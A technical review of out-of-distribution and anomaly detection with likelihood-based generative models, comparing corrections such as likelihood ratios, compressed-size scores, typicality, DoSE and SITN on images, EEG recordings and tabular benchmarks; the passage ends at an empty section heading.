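A model that fits the familiar data worse can be better at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar data come from $N(0,1)$, unfamiliar data come from $N(2,1)$, and the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 whose mean we can choose. With the correct mean of 0, the AUROC is 0.855. Moving the mean to −1 raises the AUROC to 0.919, even though the model now diverges from the familiar data by 0.5 nats. As the mean moves further left, the AUROC approaches 0.921, the best any score can achieve here, while the divergence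 grows without limit. The score gets closer to ranking inputs from left to right, which works here because the unfamiliar data are centered to the right of the familiar data. If the unfamiliar data had come from $N(-2,1)$, moving the mean to −1 would have made detection worse.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in trained models. They described the features of an ImageNet classifier with one Gaussian cluster per class, then gradually replaced the estimated shape of the clusters with a sphere. The fit to familiar data got worse at every step, and detection of unfamiliar data got better. They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA portraits. The flows with higher likelihoods on the portraits were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Both experiments show that the likelihood on familiar data, which most papers on generative models report, is a bad guide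 for choosing a detector, though neither shows that a poor fit generally helps.

### Which explanations can hold together

In terms of typical sets, the entropy of the familiar data determines the level around which their scores gather under a perfect model. The identity gives the average score for any other data and also shows why scores depend on coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates leaves both divergences unchanged but changes the entropies of continuous data, so it can move the average score of unfamiliar data above or below that of familiar data without making the model any better or worse.

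The main disagreement is over whether a perfect model could still score unfamiliar images above its training data. Le Lan and Dinh argue that it could, as do Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, and the Gaussian example proves them right for distributions that overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that it would not for collections as different as photographs and house numbers, and this follows if those collections do not overlap. Nobody knows the true distributions, so the dispute depends on how plausible it is that the collections do not overlap.

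As Le Lan and Dinh point out, even slight Gaussian noise makes any two distributions overlap because it gives every possible image some density, but that density may be tiny. Suppose that every house-number image has a root-mean-square difference of at least 20 brightness levels per colour value from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph, and that the noise has a standard deviation of one level. The noise density at a house-number image is then at least 600,000 nats below its peak around a photograph. Glow scored house-number images about 2,300 nats above photographs. If the collections are this distinct, a perfect model of the noisy photographs would still rank the house-number images last, so estimation error must be part of the explanation for Glow's result, the best-known case. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, because a perfect model with no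 overlap would give the unfamiliar data an average score of minus infinity, which no experiment shows.

The error can be large enough to produce these high likelihoods yet too small to matter in training. By the rough count above, the CIFAR-10 model assigns a total probability of about $10^{-307}$ to all typical images of house numbers. Moving that probability back to photographs would improve the training score by a negligible amount, so more data and longer training do little to correct the error. The model's architecture determines which images receive the misplaced probability. Because there are relatively few simple images, even a tiny share spread among them gives each one a high likelihood. Entropy and estimation error can therefore both contribute to these high likelihoods in the same experiment, although proponents of the two explanations disagree about how a perfect model would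 behave.

The objection from Bayes' rule also depends on whether familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. If the familiar density is zero wherever unfamiliar inputs fall, the odds that an input there is unfamiliar are infinite whatever the unfamiliar density $q$ is, and an operator would need only a perfect model of the familiar density. Where the two overlap, even a perfect model of the familiar density leaves out $q$, the other half of the ratio. Zhang's group and Le Lan and Dinh agree that no test is guaranteed to beat guessing against every possible kind of unfamiliar data. A test therefore needs an assumption about what the unfamiliar data might look like, which likelihood ratios and similar corrections provide.

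Overlap with the training data is much more plausible for gradual changes in a working camera's images than for house numbers shown to a model trained on animals. A lens that fogs over blurs familiar scenes, and a large training set probably already contains some blurred pictures. Blurred pictures have less entropy than sharp ones, and Karczewski and colleagues found that blur raised the likelihood every time. An alarm triggered only by low likelihood could therefore go off less often as the lens gets worse, and a model that fitted the training pictures better would not necessarily prevent this.

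## Corrected likelihood scores, from photographs to brain recordings

An operator who knew the density $q$ of the unfamiliar inputs, as well as the density $p$ of the familiar ones, would already have the best possible score. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test beats the likelihood ratio, which in logarithms is

$$\Lambda(x)=\log p(x)-\log q(x)$$

Flagging the inputs with the lowest $\Lambda$ gives the highest possible detection rate at every false alarm rate. For example, if familiar data come from $N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar data from $N(2,1)$, then $\Lambda(x)=2-2x$, so the best test flags the largest values of $x$ first. This is why a model with its mean in the wrong place could beat the correct model on the same data.

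In practice nobody knows $q$, so every correction to the likelihood score substitutes something for it. Plain likelihood implicitly substitutes a constant. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that if $q$ is constant, ranking inputs by $\Lambda$ is the same as ranking them by $p$. Plain likelihood is therefore the best score for unfamiliar data spread evenly over the input space. For small colour images, such data look like television static, which does not resemble images of house numbers.

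Whether data are uniform also depends on the coordinates. For example, waiting times that are uniform in minutes are not uniform after taking logarithms. Järve and colleagues suspect that there is always a coordinate system in which the unfamiliar data are uniform, but choosing it would require knowing $q$.

### A model of the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) replaced $q$ with a second generative model. The researchers were working on identifying bacteria from DNA fragments. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified, so a classifier trained on known bacteria will encounter many unknown ones in use.

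One test divided bacteria by date of discovery. Ten classes discovered before 2011 counted as familiar, and 60 classes discovered after 2016 counted as unfamiliar. An autoregressive model learned to predict the next letter (A, C, G or T) in 250-letter DNA fragments from the familiar classes. Its likelihood barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.626.

The score mostly followed the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. This can make a new species score higher than a known one. For example, suppose 60% of the letters in the known bacteria are G or C, and a crude model gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T a probability of 0.2 each. Replacing an A or T with a G or C then adds $\log(0.3/0.2)$, or 0.405, to the log-likelihood. A 250-letter fragment from a new species with 70% G and C will outscore a fragment of the same length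 from a known species with 50% by 20.3 nats, regardless of the order of the letters.

Ren and colleagues treat each input as a mixture of background $x_B$, such as the overall letter frequencies, and meaningful patterns $x_S$. If the two parts are independent, and a background model $p_0$ predicts the background as well as the main model does, subtraction removes the background:

$$\log p(x)-\log p_0(x)\approx\log p(x_S)-\log p_0(x_S)$$

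To get $p_0$, they train a second copy of the model on the same data with some of the letters, usually 10% to 20%, replaced at random. This destroys many of the patterns but roughly preserves the letter frequencies. With 10% of letters replaced, the crude model above would learn probabilities of about 0.293 and 0.207. It would favour the fragment rich in G and C by 17.5 nats, so taking the ratio would reduce the misleading gap from 20.3 nats to 2.8.

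On the real bacteria, the ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. This is a clear improvement, but the ratio is still a weak warning signal. At a threshold that correctly classifies 80% of one group, it misclassifies 47% of the other, down from 66% for the likelihood. The ratio did better on species genetically further from the known ones.

The gains on images were much larger. Under PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the likelihood of clothing pictures correlated at 0.85 with their share of black pixels, and handwritten digits have more black around them. The ratio raised the AUROC for clothing against digits from 0.089 to 0.994, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.930.

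The background model represents unfamiliar data that have the same background as the familiar data but lack their patterns. The amount of noise needed to produce such a model is a matter of judgement, and Ren and colleagues chose it using other unfamiliar data: printed letters for the clothing test, greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures for the house-number test, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the genome test. They kept these separate from the final test data and also showed that simulated unfamiliar data can be used instead. Still, the main results come from a ratio tuned with examples of what an unfamiliar input might look like.

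### Compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, observed that simple images get high likelihoods, with simplicity measured by the size of the compressed file. They corrected the score by subtracting the length $L(x)$ of that file in bits:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

Inputs with a high $S$ count as unfamiliar. The score is another likelihood ratio, because a compressor that stores an image in $L(x)$ bits behaves like a model that gives it probability $2^{-L(x)}$. The compressor's model replaces $q$ and gives higher probability to flat, repetitive images of any subject.

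The correction has to be large to reverse the average ranking under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed images of house numbers must average more than 3,300 bits (about 413 bytes) smaller than compressed photographs.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested the correction with PNG files and a continuous flow, a model that turns noise into data by following a differential equation. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.782. They also trained models on SVHN and on CelebA portraits, which Serrà's group had not done, and there the correction lowered the AUROC. For the SVHN model, it fell from 0.980 to 0.729 against CIFAR-10. For the CelebA model, it fell from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 against SVHN.

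Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also subtracted PNG sizes but used a different flow. They got 0.800 for CelebA against SVHN, where Bomatter and colleagues got 0.077. The score is a difference between two large numbers, so changing the flow or the compressor's settings may be enough to reverse the result. The method also needs a good general-purpose compressor for the data, which many kinds of measurement lack.

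### Two-sided and combined scores

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues has no explicit substitute for $q$. It can also test a single input instead of a batch. They first estimated the entropy from the model's own samples, but detection was markedly better when they used the average score of the training set instead.

The argument about uniform data also shows that this test, which uses only $p(x)$, can match the likelihood ratio only if $q$ takes the same value at every input with the same $p$. A house number and an aeroplane against a plain sky may have equal likelihoods, in which case no threshold, one-sided or two-sided, can separate them. In the experiments of Bomatter and colleagues, the images that typicality ranked as most unfamiliar were in fact CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Typicality had an AUROC of 0.790 against SVHN but 0.421 against CelebA, whose likelihoods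 overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and are more tightly concentrated.

Testing images in batches does not always work. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that an ordinary $t$-test on the average likelihoods did about as well as their procedure, which suggests that most of the procedure's power comes from the average.

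Some of the information missing from the likelihood is still in the model. The typicality test missed printed letters under PixelCNN, but a slower test that compares the images themselves, using features derived from the same model, flagged every batch of ten. However, the slower test flagged only 27% of batches of ten handwritten digits, while typicality flagged all of them.

Density of states estimation (DoSE), from a 2021 paper of that name by Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, combines several statistics $T_k$ of each input. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the log-density of the noise and the stretching term. The method fits a smooth curve $\hat p_k$ to the values of each statistic on familiar data, then adds the logarithms:

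$$\text{DoSE}(x)=\sum_k\log\hat p_k\left(T_k(x)\right)$$

Two images with the same likelihood now get different scores if the total is split differently between its terms. By the argument about uniform data, this sum would be the best use of the statistics if they were independent and if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over their values. But the statistics are not independent, because the first is the sum of the other two, so the method counts some of the evidence twice.

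Bomatter and colleagues found that DoSE did only slightly better than typicality on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.802) and CelebA (0.432). DoSE helped more with damaged photographs. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian blur, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.68 for typicality and 0.20 for plain likelihood. The result for plain likelihood supports the worry about a camera whose lens slowly fogs over.

In another combination, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) train several models and subtract the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their average, assuming that the log-likelihoods vary more between models on unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's reported performance. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because the log-likelihoods from five models varied about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

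Their own method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), drops the likelihood and tests the noise that the flow produces from an input. If the input is familiar, its thousands of noise values should look like independent draws from a bell curve. One statistic checks the shape of their distribution, and another checks for regular patterns. This is stricter than measuring the distance from a Gaussian shell, because a chessboard of +1 and −1 values lies exactly on the shell but is clearly not random noise. SITN reached 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. It also flags some familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves the plain patches visible in the noise.

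Kim and Yoon ran several of these repairs on the same flow. The table gives AUROCs for six of their ten pairs.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Plain likelihood | Background ratio | File size | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.887 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.446 | 0.800 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.625 | 0.363 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.183 | 0.574 | 0.608 |
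| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.341 | 0.969 |

All three corrections help on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that prompted most of this research, but each does badly on some other pair. The background ratio and the file-size correction do worst on digits against clothing, where plain likelihood already worked well. Kim and Yoon replaced pixels at a fixed rate of 20%, whereas Ren's group tuned the rate, so these figures may understate how well a tuned ratio can perform. But an operator with no examples of unfamiliar data cannot be sure of tuning the rate well.

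### Densities of learned features

Another approach leaves the likelihood uncorrected but computes it on a different representation of the input, in the hope that unfamiliar inputs will lie in sparse regions of the new space. Kirichenko's group, for example, trained normalizing flows on a classifier's features instead of pixels.

Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on the familiar data, and computed log-likelihoods from the diffusion model's probability-flow equation. They used the OpenOOD benchmark, which sorts unfamiliar image collections into "near" (similar to the familiar images) and "far". The last column gives the best result among six established detectors that use the same classifier.

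| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Diffusion likelihood | Single Gaussian | Best established detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, the features removed the best-known inversion, with an AUROC of 0.933 against SVHN, compared with the 0.1 or so that pixel likelihoods usually give. On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the diffusion likelihood was close to guessing when the outliers resembled the training data. A single Gaussian, fitted in under a minute, beat the diffusion model, which had trained for almost 19 hours. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes. They may be right, but density in feature space evidently isn't a dependable score by itself.

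Using a model's features also involves assumptions about $q$. A classifier learns to keep whatever separates its classes and may discard the rest, so a density fitted to its features can miss other changes. Encoders trained on large and varied collections should discard less. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests four such encoders, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. It models their features of Cityscapes street scenes with five methods, ranging from average similarity to a RealNVP flow.

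Their tests covered objects on the road, changes such as fog, and combinations of the two. The features of the large encoders gave better detection than existing methods, and discarding the flagged images improved the accuracy of a network that labels the parts of a street scene. The monitor needs no access to that network, which is useful when a supplier does not disclose how it works. But setting the threshold requires a few unfamiliar images, so the alarm depends partly on assumptions about the shifts it will meet.

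### Noise controlled by an encoder

Kim and Yoon combine a flow on pixels with a pretrained encoder in a method they call Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). They start from the entropy decomposition and use noise to raise the entropy of unfamiliar data. In a first experiment, they added Gaussian noise only to the unfamiliar images, which came from SVHN. With a standard deviation above about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels, the AUROC came close to 1. A real detector cannot add noise selectively in this way, because the unfamiliar images have not yet been identified.

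SPEM uses similarity to decide how much noise each image gets:

1. ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, computes features for every familiar training image, and the method stores them.
2. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the new features and the stored ones.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to every pixel value, with $\alpha=0.4$.
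4. The flow scores the noisy image, and a low likelihood raises the alarm.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.80 gets four times as much. A theorem supports this by giving a lower bound on the average gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, which grows when the unfamiliar images get more noise. The proof treats the amount of noise as independent of the image, although in the method it is not.

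Kim and Yoon also tried a version in which the encoder still sets the amount of noise, but the flow receives only the noise, not the image. The table compares both versions with the similarity $\lambda$ used without a flow.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Plain likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.0256 | 0.9915 | 0.9942 | 0.9954 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.0277 | 0.9359 | 0.9460 | 0.9530 |
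| CelebA | SVHN | 0.0163 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.6346 | 0.9830 | 0.9876 | 0.9894 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.8797 | 0.9206 | 0.9440 | 0.9445 |

On these five pairs, the encoder alone did at least as well as either version. Kim and Yoon read the noise-only result as evidence that entropy, more than visual content, governs a flow's likelihoods. It is good evidence for that, but it also means that the detection comes from the encoder. With thousands of pixel values, the measured strength of the noise differs from its intended strength by only a percent or so. The flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so its score is roughly a decreasing function of $\lambda$ with a little randomness added. Any other function that falls as noise grows would produce nearly the same ranking.

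Kim and Yoon tested whether the flow can add anything when the similarity signal is weak, though they do not claim to beat similarity in general. With SVHN as the familiar data, they drew $\lambda$ at random from two overlapping bell curves, which gave it an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.816 against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA. Because these values of $\lambda$ were not computed from the images, the gain must come from the flow. The experiment therefore shows that SPEM keeps some of the flow's information. But an operator would have done better on these three pairs without adding noise to the images, since the flow's plain likelihood had already scored at least 0.995 that way.

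### Brain recordings

Researchers developed most of these corrections on a few pairs of image datasets, so their success might have depended on those pairs. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested three likelihood-based scores and SITN on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In one dataset, TUAB, neurologists labelled recordings from more than 2,300 people as normal or abnormal. The other, CAUEEG, covers 1,122 people labelled as normal, mildly impaired or having dementia.

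Each two-second segment of the brain recordings has 19 channels with 100 readings per second. That makes 3,800 values, close to the 3,072 in a small colour image. A continuous flow learned the distribution of the segments without labels, and a separate classifier learned the diagnoses. No person appeared in both the training and the test data.

To make unfamiliar data, Bomatter and Gouk altered the test recordings in five ways that can occur in a clinic, each at three settings. They changed the sampling rate, shuffled the channels, changed the electrode used as the voltage reference, filtered out slow activity, and filtered out fast activity. Each altered segment has an unaltered counterpart, so differences between patients cannot explain the results. The table gives AUROCs measured by Bomatter and colleagues. The first results are for one strong alteration of each kind on TUAB, followed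 by averages over all fifteen conditions in each EEG dataset and over 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Test | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz, read as 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Reference moved to the crown of the head | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Activity below 8 Hz reduced | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
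| Activity above 15 Hz reduced | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| TUAB average | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| CAUEEG average | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Damaged photographs, average | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

In all three averages, the four methods rank in the same order as they did on photographs. The inversion also recurs, with likelihood scoring an AUROC below 0.5 in nine of the fifteen conditions on each dataset. These nine were all the conditions that changed the sampling rate or filtered the signal. Reducing fast activity smooths a recording much as blur smooths a photograph, and it produced a stronger inversion than the usual results for house numbers. The segments with the highest likelihoods were completely flat, as a recording might be if an electrode had failed. More training data made likelihood worse at detecting the change to 200 Hz.

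The ranking can change for particular alterations. Shuffling the channels or moving the reference usually lowers the likelihood, and plain likelihood beat typicality in all six such conditions on both datasets. It also beat typicality on photographs when SVHN was the familiar collection. Typicality is a two-sided test, so it loses some sensitivity to low scores by also checking for high ones. An engineer who knew that the likely faults all lower the likelihood would do better with plain likelihood.

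Small changes remained hard to detect. When Bomatter and Gouk shuffled only two channels on TUAB, typicality reached an AUROC of 0.521, DoSE 0.543 and SITN 0.754. They also tested a simple density score, which fits Gaussians to the classifier's features and measures each segment's distance from the nearest one. For recordings with reduced activity below 8 Hz, its AUROC was 0.285 on TUAB and 0.153 on CAUEEG, so unfamiliar inputs can look too familiar in feature space as well.

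Bomatter and Gouk helped to invent SITN, which won in nearly every condition, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence. They also left out the background ratio and the file-size correction, so this benchmark can't show how those two would rank on EEG. The alterations are artificial, though a comparison of the two hospitals' data gives some idea of a natural shift. DoSE and SITN hardly separated TUAB from CAUEEG when trained on TUAB, with AUROCs below 0.55, but reached 0.703 and 0.740 when trained on CAUEEG. TUAB may be varied enough to include most of what CAUEEG contains.

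Bomatter and Gouk also checked whether the alarms prevented wrong diagnoses. The TUAB classifier was right on 80.5% of unaltered segments. When they mixed in an equal number of copies with the 200 Hz error, accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the copies, barely above chance. Rejecting the segments flagged by SITN, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms, removed about half of the mixture and brought accuracy on the rest back to 80.7%. Rejecting the segments on which the classifier was least confident gave only 69.3%.

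On unaltered recordings, the ranking of the two alarms reversed. Refusing uncertain cases, which made up 12% of segments, raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while SITN raised it only to 80.8%. Using both alarms together gave 84.1% on both the unaltered recordings and the mixture, because SITN caught faulty recordings and the uncertainty alarm caught ordinary recordings that were hard to diagnose.

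## Anomaly detection in tabular data

Plain likelihood has its best record on tabular data, where each row might be a payment, a patient or a machine reading and each column is a feature. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a flow's uncorrected likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 datasets, and the likelihood had the best average result. Two of the three researchers had also developed SPEM, which corrects image likelihoods by adding noise to the images.

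The datasets come from *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark that includes almost all publicly available datasets for tabular anomaly detection. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) reports that they range from 80 to 619,326 rows and from 3 to 1,555 features. The benchmark also has ten image and text datasets, which pretrained networks have converted into rows of features.

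### The plain score against 13 detectors

For each dataset, Kim and colleagues trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half together with all the anomalies. The model was NICE, a simpler predecessor of RealNVP whose coupling layers shift values without rescaling them. The stretching term is therefore the same for every row, and the score depends only on how far from the origin the network $f$ places the row:

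$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac12\|f(x)\|^2+\text{constant}$$

The table compares this score with some other methods. DRL and ICL are neural networks that learn a representation of normal rows. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a row with the density around its neighbours, and an isolation forest measures how few random splits it takes to separate a row from the rest.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank out of 14 | Ranked first or second | Ranked ninth or lower |
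|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE likelihood | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 40% | 6% |
| DRL | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 21% | 9% |
| ICL | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 30% | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 17% | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.8014 | 6.23 | 19% | 21% |

The likelihood's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, and was between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others. The typicality test, which helped on some image pairs, lowered the mean AUROC to 0.8184. More flexible flows did not help either. RealNVP reached 0.8480, and a masked autoregressive flow trained stably on only seven datasets, and NICE beat it on five of them.

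These results look much better than those from an earlier test by Kirichenko and colleagues on two particle physics datasets. They trained RealNVP on one class of events, either signal or background, and treated the other class as unfamiliar. The AUROCs were 0.838 and 0.707 on HEPMASS, which has 15 features, and 0.727 and 0.876 on MINIBOONE, which has 50. The familiar class had the higher average likelihood in all four cases, but the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped considerably.

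Kim and colleagues object that overlap alone does not show that the likelihood is at fault. The two classes may simply be hard to tell apart, and the earlier test included no other detectors to check this.

### A relative definition of failure

To separate a fault in the model from a hard dataset, Kim and colleagues define a "counterintuitive" failure by comparison with rival detectors. Let $A_0$ be the AUROC of the likelihood and $A_1,\dots,A_k$ those of the rivals. A failure must meet two conditions:

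- The share of rivals with $A_i>A_0$ is greater than a threshold $\beta$.
- Among those better rivals, the smallest gap $A_i-A_0$ is greater than a threshold $\gamma$.

They tried values of $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6, and none of the 47 tables meets both conditions. CIFAR-10 against SVHN clearly meets both, since Glow's likelihood has an AUROC of 0.064 there and the rival detectors they cite exceed 0.90.

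Yeast does not count as a failure, although its AUROC is 0.4652. Only seven of the 13 competing detectors did better, the closest by 0.0002. Eight of the 13 were also below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.6315. Kim and colleagues conclude that the dataset is hard for detectors in general. That may be true, but an AUROC below 0.5 still means that the model tends to assign anomalies higher likelihoods than normal data. Yeast was the only dataset on which the typicality test clearly helped, raising the AUROC by about 8%, which suggests that the likelihoods of some anomalies are too high, as they are for images of house numbers.

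Because the definition uses the smallest gap, one weak rival can keep a poor result from counting as a failure. Suppose the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.40, twelve rivals have 0.95 and one has 0.41. The smallest gap is only 0.01, so this would not be a failure. Kim and colleagues also tried the average gap and the largest gap, and still found no failures. But the largest gap on any table was 0.1663, on yeast, so there could be no failures at a threshold of 0.3 or more. That largest gap is more informative than the absence of failures, because it shows that no rival far outperformed the likelihood on any table.

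Lowering $\gamma$ shows that the definition of failure is far from what a user needs. Once $\gamma$ is below 0.001, Lymphography is the first table to count as a failure, even though the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.9746 there. The likelihood ranked ninth or lower on three tables, and its AUROC was above 0.97 on all of them. On WPBC it ranked sixth, but its AUROC was 0.5051, which is practically chance.

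The relative definition suits a researcher who wants to know whether flows have a defect that other detectors lack. A hospital or bank needs an absolute measure, because it has to know how many anomalies it will miss at a false alarm rate it can tolerate. If every detector is close to guessing, it may be best to use none of them. The relative definition only helps to choose between detectors that are already good enough.

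Even a high AUROC may not be good enough when anomalies are rare. On optdigits, a table of handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues report that the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.9205 but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.2725. The second figure is the share of flagged rows that are real anomalies, averaged over all detection rates, so on average almost three-quarters of the alarms are false.

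### Lower dimension

Kim and colleagues argue that inversion is rare in tables partly because tables have fewer dimensions than images. Most tables in the benchmark have under 100 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Their argument extends the entropy decomposition of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If the features of normal rows are independent and the model is perfect, the average advantage of normal rows is a sum over the $d$ features:

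$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\mathrm{KL}(q_i\|p_i)+H(q_i)-H(p_i)\right)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the distributions of feature $i$ in normal and anomalous rows. If every term is at or below some fixed negative value, the sum falls at least in proportion to $d$, and the AUROC usually approaches zero as features are added. Kim and colleagues also allow correlation within separate blocks of features, but that version of the theorem only limits how negative the sum can be.

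To test the argument, they reduced images to fewer dimensions using independent component analysis, which rewrites data as a combination of roughly independent parts, and then trained RealNVP on the components. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
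| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Fewer dimensions made the inversions milder, as predicted, and also weakened detection where the likelihood already worked. But with 30 components, about as many as an ordinary table has features, all three inverted pairs still had an AUROC below 0.5. More dimensions magnify a difference in likelihood but don't determine its direction. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the unfamiliar data have a quarter of the variance, the AUROC is already 0.02 with ten features.

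Low dimension is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why anomalies in tables rarely receive higher likelihoods than normal rows. The anomalies in these tables may be more varied than the normal rows, or lie far from them, which would make the sum positive. Nobody can check this directly, because the true entropies are unknown.

The evidence from real tables is also mixed. InternetAds has 1,555 features, the most in the benchmark, yet the likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.8746 on it. When Kim and colleagues compressed the table to 500 principal components, the directions in which the rows vary most, the AUROC fell to 0.8180. Keeping only 450 of those components raised it to 0.8579, but no compressed version matched the full table. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is not conclusive.

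In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues drew normal and anomalous data from Gaussians with the same entropy but different means. A perfect model would give the normal data the higher average score in any dimension, but NICE's AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension grew into the thousands. The decline disappeared when they replaced the network's ReLU-like activation function with a hyperbolic tangent, so it probably has more to do with how the network learns than with dimension itself.

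### Weaker correlation between features

The other proposed reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues attributed inversion to the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which is common to nearly all pictures, whereas a relation between, say, age and blood pressure is specific to one kind of table.

Kim and colleagues measured correlation indirectly through intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which data can vary independently. Points along a curved line in a room, for example, have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one. The researchers estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points and divided it by the number of features. In simulated data, the estimate fell as they strengthened the correlation.

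CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 11, or 0.4% of its 3,072 values, and SVHN has 7, or 0.2%. The ratios are much higher for the tabular datasets, at 42% for satellite (15 of 36 features) and 81% for waveform (17 of 21). This supports the claim that features in tables are less correlated than pixels in images, but it does not separate the effect of correlation from that of dimension, because the images also have far more values in total.

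Kim and colleagues then looked at the 28 tables on which the likelihood ranked third or lower, and found that 82% had a ratio below 0.5. This would support their explanation if low ratios were less common among the 19 tables where the likelihood ranked first or second, but they do not report the share for those tables.

The benchmark's image features are harder to fit into this account. The CIFAR-10 features have an intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 512, or 4.5%, which is closer to the ratio for raw images than to the ratios for the tables above, yet the likelihood still had an AUROC of 0.9527 on them. Kim and colleagues point out that 4.5% is much higher than the 0.4% for raw pixels, but a low ratio evidently does not prevent good detection.

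Correlation between features can even help detection if the anomalies break it. Kim and colleagues modelled the dependence between features in the satellite table, then generated normal rows from that model and anomalies with independent features. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.9999. Detection seems to depend on whether anomalies share the regularities that the flow has learned, and these anomalies did not.

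### Where the result may not carry over

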